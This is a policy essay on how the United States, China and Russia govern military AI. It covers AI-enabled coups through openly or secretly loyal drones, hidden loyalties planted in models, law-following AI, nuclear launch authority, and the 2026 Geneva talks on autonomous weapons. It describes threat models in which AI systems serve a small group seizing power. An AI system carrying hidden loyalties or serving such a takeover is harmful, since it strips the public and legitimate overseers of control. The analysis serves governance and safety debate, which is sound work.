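A court martial can consider whether a person of ordinary sense would have known that an order was unlawful, but it cannot apply that test to a drone. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three ways AI could let a few people seize power without persuading many others: AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, they could have hidden loyalties, or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

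In the United States, a drone force openly loyal to one leader would be hard to recognise as a danger, because obeying the president would look like ordinary civilian control. The difference would appear only if the president gave an unlawful order or stayed in office past the end of a term. Officers, who have sworn to defend the Constitution, could then stop obeying. Drones could do so only if someone had designed them to, which Directive 3000.09 does not require.

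In China such loyalty would match what the army already teaches, since the CMC tells soldiers to be loyal to Xi by name. The Central Committee would have the most to lose, because its formal power to replace the chairman would have little effect if the weapons around the capital still followed his orders. In Russia the president already has a National Guard that answers directly to him, and if machines replaced its soldiers, no party or parliament would be strong enough to object.

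The United States is vulnerable to someone planting a hidden loyalty in its military AI because private companies train its most capable models and the Pentagon's testing office has half its former staff. But it has several suppliers, so a corrupted model from one company need not spread to every weapon. China and Russia have powerful agencies that hunt for disloyal people, but those agencies know much less about finding hidden loyalties in software, and may plant them themselves. In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the agency responsible for watching the Soviet army, helped lead the coup attempt against Gorbachev.

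Exclusive access to uniquely capable AI is more plausible in the United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, than in Russia. In the United States, the group with access could be a few executives, or a few officials whom a company has secretly supplied. In China, the party can intervene in AI companies, which makes a private plot harder but could help a faction within the top leadership. A Russian plotter would find control of the elite drone units more useful.

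One objection is that machines still need people, since even small drones have crews and mechanics can refuse to charge the batteries. This is an obstacle today, but it may matter less in a coup than in a war, because a coup can be carried out with batteries charged the day before. Davidson and colleagues also note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not step in. Plotters with a modest number of machines would still need other forces to hesitate, as most Russian ground units did in June 2023.

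### Weapons that obey only lawful commanders

The same technology could also stop a coup. Many American nuclear weapons have carried electronic locks since the 1960s, and their crews cannot use them without a code from higher command. If Wagner's air defence launchers had needed a new code from the General Staff every few hours, the crews could not have shot down the aircraft sent against them. The six drones would likewise stop working for a captain who joined a mutiny. Machines also cannot be drawn into a coup by friendship with the plotters, fear of them or unpaid wages, as soldiers can.

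A lock of this kind can be added without removing anyone's power to refuse. If firing requires both a valid code and a willing human crew, mutineers can't fire without the code, and the crew can still refuse a leader who has it. The problem arises when the code alone is enough to make the weapon attack.

Codes offer less protection against plotters who already hold high office. The Soviet plotters included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so almost any order they sent would have carried genuine codes. They also had a legal argument. Under the Soviet constitution, the vice-president took over if the president could not continue, and they announced that Mikhail Gorbachev was ill. A weapon built to check an order's legality as well as its code would have had to verify whether he was too ill to continue.

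### Software that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when the people they serve order them to. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman", and are especially worried about governments replacing officials who might have refused with such agents. They think the law could impose duties on AI agents directly, without treating them as persons with rights.

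The proposal would restore some of the possibility of refusal that is lost when software replaces soldiers, and perhaps add to it. Refusing an order can end a soldier's career or lead to prison, as Xu found, but those risks wouldn't deter software. Software would also apply the same standard in every unit, whereas human refusal depends on who is in command.

The main difficulty with software that refuses unlawful orders is choosing whose reading of the law it should follow. Justice Department lawyers concluded that the boat strikes of 2025 were lawful, and many outside experts in the law of war disagreed. Software that followed the department would seldom refuse the president anything, because the president appoints the department's leaders. Courts are more independent, but they rarely rule before an attack, and American courts mostly decline to review attacks afterwards. If the software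 followed its maker's reading, unelected engineers would decide which of the president's orders the military carries out.

One partial solution is to hold software to the same standard as soldiers, so that it refuses only manifestly unlawful orders and leaves disputed questions to people. It would then refuse to fire on shipwrecked survivors but would probably support a National Guard deployment whose legality judges were still debating. Even in the clear case, the software would have to recognise that the people in the water are shipwrecked.

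A disagreement between the president and Congress is harder to handle. Suppose a statute forbids further strikes on a country, and the president orders one, arguing that the statute is unconstitutional. A captain can consult a superior or a military lawyer, and can resign. Software that always followed the statute would let Congress block the president's use of force with a law that a court might later strike down. Software that always followed the president would leave Congress's limits binding only on human personnel. *Little v. Barreme* suggests that the statute should prevail, but the Supreme Court decided that case years after the ship capture at issue.

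The problem is simpler in China because Chinese law places the armed forces under the Party. Software that followed the law there would obey the chairman in almost every case, and it would have had no legal grounds to question the order that Xu doubted. Prosecutors accused Xu of saying that the state, not the Party, should have issued the order. He denied it, and Torigian thinks he mentioned the legislature without questioning the Party's command. Even a hedged reference to the legislature was dangerous, which suggests that an engineer who programmed a weapon to consult it would also be in danger. Russian legislators have backdated changes to defence law, so software with up-to-date legal data could classify the same order as unlawful one day and lawful the next.

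### Two supreme commanders

Suppose a country's leader drops out of contact during a crisis. At 9 p.m. the deputy announces that the leader is too ill to govern, claims supreme command and orders a drone regiment to close the roads to the legislature. At 10 p.m. the leader appears on video, apparently well, and orders the drones to stay on the ground. Both orders carry valid codes. None of the three states has published a rule for what a weapon system should do in this situation, so its designers would have to work from the rules for people.

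**The United States** has the most detailed rules. Under the Constitution's Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice-president becomes acting president only when he or she and a majority of the cabinet send a written declaration to the leaders of both houses of Congress. Until they do, the vice-president's announcement has no effect, the president still commands, and the drones stay grounded. Once they have sent it, the president cannot regain command by video and must also write to Congress. The vice-president and cabinet then have four days to contest the president's recovery. If they do, Congress generally has 21 days to decide.

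The amendment does not state plainly who commands during those four days. Most scholars believe the vice-president does, as its drafters intended, but no court has ruled on the question. Even if it were settled, an order to close the roads to Congress could be unlawful whoever gave it.

**China's** rules are clearer at first. A vice-chairman of the CMC only assists the chairman, so the order at nine has no authority and the chairman's order at ten does. If the chairman stayed missing, the rules would not settle who commands, because neither the party's charter nor the state constitution names an acting chairman. The Central Committee could choose a new chairman, but under the party's rules its meetings depend on the missing leader.

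If the committee met anyway and removed the chairman, he might reappear and call the meeting improper. The party's commission might then have a new chairman while the state's commission kept the old one until the legislature acted. It has also been unclear what form a valid order must take. Torigian reports that in May 1989 some in the military believed an order was legitimate only if Deng Xiaoping, Zhao Ziyang and Yang Shangkun all signed it. An engineer writing the rule for a drone would have to specify how many signatures an order needs.

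**Russia's** constitution puts the prime minister in charge if the president cannot serve, but neither it nor any published law specifies who determines this. The order at nine may therefore be a lawful succession or the start of a coup, depending on the president's medical condition, which his own staff may conceal. In November 1996 Yeltsin signed his powers over to the prime minister before heart surgery and took them back by decree the next day. That works well when the president cooperates, but in a real dispute the officers who control the codes would choose whose order reached the drones, much as the army chose between two claimants in 1993.

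A rule that grounds the drones whenever two people claim command would not be neutral, because it would help whichever of them wants the drones grounded. In this case that is the leader. If the deputy had wanted them grounded and the leader had needed them to protect the legislature, the rule would have helped the deputy. It would also let an enemy ground the regiment with a convincing fake video.

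A narrower rule could block only new orders to use force inside the country and leave air defence running. Somebody would have to lift the block. In the United States, the leaders of the two houses of Congress could confirm which declarations they had received without having to command anything. In China and Russia, the official who did this job would probably owe their position to one of the two claimants.

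## What a promise of human control commits each state to

In a contest between two supreme commanders, much depends on who holds valid codes. Governments have thought hardest about such codes for nuclear weapons. American, Chinese and Russian leaders all intend people to decide on nuclear use, but they entrust the decision to different people and protect it in different ways. The same promise of human control can therefore commit each state to something different.

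### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on American nuclear weapons, Peter Feaver described the central difficulty of control. Leaders want the weapons *always* to work when they order an attack, even if the enemy has struck first. They also want the weapons *never* to go off otherwise, whether by accident, theft or the act of a rogue officer. Most measures that help with one aim make the other harder. For example, a lock that needs a code from the capital keeps a mutinous crew from firing, but if the capital is destroyed, a loyal crew can't fire either.

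American land-based missiles show the trade-off between preventing a wrongful launch and being able to launch after an attack. Five underground launch centres share control of fifty missiles, and officers in two of them must normally turn their keys to launch. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each centre has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly turning its keys and an even chance of surviving an attack, and that the centres fail independently.

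| Centres that must agree | Chance of a wrongful launch | Chance of a launch when ordered, after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 200 | 97% |
| Two | 1 in 100,000 | 81% |
| All five | Practically zero | 3% |

Feaver calls tight central control *assertive* and looser control *delegative*. He expects leaders who distrust their officers to prefer assertive control and leaders who fear a sudden attack on the capital to prefer delegative control, so a leader with both worries has no good choice.

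### Who can order a nuclear attack

**The United States** publishes the most about how it controls nuclear weapons. The president alone can order a nuclear attack, without the agreement of the defence secretary or Congress. A military aide carries a briefcase of attack options, and the president has a card of codes. To order an attack, the president contacts a military command centre, reads out the matching code to prove their identity, and chooses an option. The centre then sends an encrypted message, which crews compare with codes in their safes.

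The card shows that the caller is the president, but no step in the procedure checks whether the order is lawful. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, said at a Senate hearing in 2017 that he didn't know exactly what would happen if he told the president he was not ready to proceed.

Parts of the American system are also secret. Declassified papers show that President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The public learned the details decades later, and the US government does not disclose whether any commander has such authority now.

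**China's** defence white papers place its nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission (CMC), and China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It has not published how crews authenticate an order, or whether the chairman needs the agreement of the party's top leaders. If the account of the CMC's work rules that Snape cites is accurate, the chairman must sign anything issued in its name. The CMC now consists of Xi, its chairman, and one other man, so Xi would probably make any CMC decision to release nuclear weapons.

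Western analysts believe that China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, a practice that strongly favours "never". The Pentagon has reported a shift towards "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch before the incoming warheads landed. If the Pentagon is right, China is weakening "never" to strengthen "always", and the software that interprets its radar and satellite data will matter much more.

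**Russia's** nuclear deterrence policy, which President Putin updated in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. The president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff are each reported to have a portable terminal called Cheget. The terminal sends launch permission to the General Staff, which passes the order to the crews. Boris Yeltsin said he used his terminal for the first time in January 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Analysts disagree about whether the president's permission is enough or whether one of the other two must add a code.

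Russia also has Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 in case an attack killed its leaders. The head of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. Most of what outsiders know about how it works comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on it, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). In their accounts it has five steps:

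1. The leadership switches the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on the country's soil.
3. The system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff, and waits if it can.
4. If it can't, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If they decide to launch, rockets fly over the country and radio the order to the surviving missiles.

According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered leaving out the officers but decided against it. Russia has not disclosed whether the current version still needs them. Yarynich defended the system by arguing that a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. This is a good argument that automation can sometimes help prevent a mistaken launch.

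With the officers in place, Perimeter meets a promise that humans will decide. But software determines when the decision passes from the president to whichever officers are on shift.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both governments reported afterwards that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no document and set up no way to check compliance.

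The sentence rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons without a human decision, which neither government was known to want. The human who decides is the president in the United States and presumably the chairman in China, so neither country had to change anything. The promise was still worth having because it gave officials in both countries something to cite against a future proposal to automate the decision, and it showed that the two could agree on something about military AI during a bad period in their relations.

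The promise does not cover anything that happens before the decision. Software may interpret the warning, choose the targets and advise the leader on how to respond, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may contribute little to the decision.

The Soviet Union came close to such a case on 26 September 1983, when its satellite warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. The sentence from Lima would allow a government to replace an officer like Petrov with software, as long as the leader still made the final decision.

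Arithmetic shows why his kind of judgement matters. Suppose that warning software detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a crisis severe enough to raise the chance of an attack that day to one in 100, an alarm has about a 99 per cent chance of being real. The sensors and software are equally good in both cases, but the political situation differs, and a leader who hears only that the system is "99 per cent accurate" will not know which case applies.

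The United States has made a wider promise on its own. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" ought to cover warning and advice. The first version of an American declaration on military AI, in February 2023, included similar words, but the version that other states joined that November omitted them. Washington has since suspended its work on that declaration, according to Just Security. The Senate's proposed ban on AI launch decisions is closer to the narrow promise made in Lima.

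Russia does not appear to have made a matching pledge, although an American official publicly asked Moscow and Beijing for one in May 2024. Russia's policy document implies that a human decides, because it names the president, but it does not mention AI. There is no clear public sign that Donald Trump and Xi have jointly repeated the Lima sentence since Trump returned to office in January 2025.

In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, urging nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the weapons. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia both opposed it (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had already accepted the principle it voted against. Both states more likely voted no because they object to other states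 having a say in how they command their nuclear forces than because they want machines to launch missiles.

### Votes on autonomous weapons

The three states' votes on autonomous weapons are a poor guide to how they control the weapons. Russia voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in December 2023 and China abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024), while the United States voted in favour. The United States also supported the next resolution, which passed by 166 votes to 3, with Russia again opposed (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). In December 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting no and China abstained on a resolution that passed by 164 votes to 6 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Support apparently stayed at about the same level in 2026, when Stop Killer Robots published *163 states support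 UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The text of Directive 3000.09 stayed the same between December 2024 and December 2025, so an American captain needed the same approvals for the drones even though the United States had changed its vote. A new president had taken office in between, and the government's view of international rules had changed with him. The United States also turned against a broader resolution on military AI in 2025. Klare reports that its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology.

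Even non-binding texts have lost support. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed a declaration on military AI, and the United States and China both declined (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*).

On 4 September 2026, the United States, China and Russia all accepted a report in Geneva that requires "control and human judgement" in the use of autonomous weapons. The UN expert group, which works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had spent three years on the report.

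Other delegates' statements at a meeting the following week, recorded in a United Nations transcript, help explain how this was possible. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise the control "directly or indirectly". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France's delegate listed other subjects the group had left unsettled, including legal reviews of modified weapons, testing standards, limits on a weapon's power to change its own mission, and how accountability would work.

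Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye put on record how it interpreted the references to control, according to a second United Nations transcript. In its view, they created no new legal standard, did not require constant direct human control, and did not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Russia could easily accept the report on that interpretation, since it wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

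### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

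*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of the account is second-hand because the final bargaining took place behind closed doors. By Thursday evening delegates had put brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the operative parts of the proposal. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the commitment to a binding text. At about two on Saturday morning, under the draft, the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the experts were only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

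The experts have 2027 and 2028 to produce an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding, according to Jurist. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward. That is a fair description, because the previous mandate, quoted in a report by the United Nations (2025), asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument". But any of the three powers can block the process at every stage, so it is very unlikely to produce a text that changes how one of them commands its forces.

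### A standard with no name in it

The Geneva report is easy to accept because each government can decide for itself whom the people in control answer to. An American delegate can read "control" as control by officers who answer to an elected president, and a Chinese delegate can read it as control by officers who answer to the Party. Any text that specified one of these readings would lose the support of one of the two governments.

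A standard of human control is hard to verify. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors cannot count human control of a drone in the same way, and a wrecked drone rarely shows what limits its crew had set. Even if an inspector checked the software of an intact drone, engineers could install a different version the next day.

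If the promise doesn't name who must exercise control, the inspector also does not know whom to ask. If a Chinese drone destroyed a bus, the captain could refer the inspector to the regiment's party committee, and the committee could say that the commander had acted alone in an emergency. They are all human, so the weapon was in some sense under human control, but nobody has shown that the right person exercised it.

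If a treaty required each state to name its own responsible offices, the parties could avoid judging one another's constitutions. China could name a department of the Central Military Commission, and the United States could name an under secretary. Outsiders could then compare what a state did with what it had declared.

### What outsiders could check

The simplest start would be for each state to publish which office must approve a type of autonomous weapon, which changes need fresh approval, and how senior a commander must be to launch one. This would give investigators a person to question and make it harder to change the rules quietly, though it would not prove that anyone followed them. The United States already publishes much of this in Directive 3000.09. Russia keeps its concept for military AI secret but could name a defence ministry official with little political difficulty.

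Of the three states, China would find it hardest to publish its rules. The rules that matter belong to the Party, and publishing them would invite foreigners and Chinese officers to judge whether the Party had kept them. A truthful list might also reveal that many decisions need one man's approval.

**Incident notification** means telling another state promptly when a weapon has gone astray or hit something it should not have. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of any accident or unauthorised act that might lead to a nuclear detonation. The need is just as clear for autonomous weapons, because a drone that crosses a border by mistake looks the same as one sent deliberately.

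In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus had warned the Poles that stray drones were approaching, and a Polish general confirmed the warning. Russia said it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland, but the Polish government concluded that the incursion was deliberate. A warning like this therefore reassures people only if they can check it. The receiving state can compare it with radar tracks and wreckage, and learn over several incidents how reliable the sender is.

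China would probably find it hardest to give quick and honest notice of an accident. Officers who fear a purge have reason to delay bad news, and a message to a foreign government would have to pass through a commission whose chairman is responsible for all its work. An apology for a stray drone could look like the chairman's admission of failure. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister, who had no operational authority, declined a call from his American counterpart. Russia's defence ministry could send a notice sooner, but few governments would rely on it after Gerasimov's claim to have taken Kupiansk.

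**Logs kept for inquiry** would record the limits a commander set, the software version, what the weapon detected and who authorised the launch. Armies will not publish such records during a war, but they could prove later that they had not altered the logs. A computer can reduce a file to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone edits a single letter of the file. An army could deposit each day's hashes with a neutral government. After a disputed strike, the army would give investigators the log, and they would recompute its hash and compare it with the deposited one. This method does not detect a log that was false from the beginning. It also does not help if the only record was on a drone that exploded out of contact, though the captain's launch order would survive.

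Russia would probably resist traceability most. In its papers for the UN, it names the official who assigns a mission as responsible but rejects traceability as an international standard. A reliable log would connect that official to a particular strike. The chain of command above the official leads to the president, with no independent institution in between to take the blame or order a correction. Russian leaders might well want such logs for themselves, since cameras and records would expose the false reports they get from the front, but they would object to anyone else reading the logs.

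The American system could accommodate logs more easily, because Congress and inspectors general can already demand records. The US government might still not welcome a foreign inquiry. The Pentagon had not released its own findings on the school in Minab eight months after the attack, and its suppliers would want to protect their trade secrets.

**Exchanges between militaries** would let officers explain to one another how they approve, test and supervise these weapons. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges in September 2026 to build confidence, and India suggested that states use the Geneva meetings to compare national practice. American and Soviet naval officers met regularly under a 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea, even in bad years of the Cold War. Officers from two armies could compare, for instance, how they test whether reviewers catch planted errors, without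 revealing their scores. It would still be hard to confirm that their answers were frank, but if an officer had never heard of a procedure his government had published, that would suggest the procedure was not being followed.

Russian officers would have the most to fear from such conversations. The service that watches them looks mainly for treason, and sharing only cleared material may not protect them. Anatoly Maslov, a Siberian physicist who worked on hypersonic flight, was sentenced to 14 years for treason in 2024. Colleagues at his institute had written that experts checked the scientists' publications and conference papers for secrets beforehand. An officer asked to discuss a drone's software faults with Americans would remember that case.

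China's Communist Party treats contact between armies as a favour it can withdraw, and it cancelled several channels in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. A 1999 US law also limits contact by restricting what American forces may show the Chinese army. The president could not relax that law without Congress.

### Existing law or a treaty

Reuters reports, from an interview with the chair of the expert group, that the United States and Russia argue existing law is enough. The law of war applies whatever weapon an army uses. It already requires commanders, including the captain in the valley, to attack only military targets, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. On this view, a new treaty could fix definitions while the technology is still changing, and might forbid weapons that turned out to spare civilians. It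 would also put states that obeyed it at a disadvantage to those that didn't.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the old rules assume a person looks at a target and judges it. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not specify how well a commander must be able to predict a drone's behaviour, or how large a box is too large. The ICRC (2026) would have states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. That would rule out a bridge or a house that becomes a target because of how the enemy uses it. The captain's order to attack tracked military vehicles would probably meet both limits, but an order to attack any moving car would not. According to Jurist, campaigners count 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules.

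Members of this convention have banned a weapon before any army used it widely. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people, and all three powers later joined the ban. But blinding lasers promised little military advantage, whereas armies in Ukraine already want drones that can operate under jamming.

States that give up on the Geneva talks could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. None of the three powers joined the mine ban treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the three could still affect what other armies buy and what companies are willing to sell, but it would not bind the largest users.

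The argument that existing law suffices is strongest on what commanders must not do. It is much weaker on proof, because the law of war does not require a state to publish who approved a weapon or to preserve the record of its attack. A new treaty that only repeated the words "control and human judgement" would have the same weakness. Requiring states to name the office that approved a weapon and to keep the log of its attack would be more useful than refining how the treaty describes control, and both requirements could apply equally to an army that answers to a parliament, a party or a single leader.
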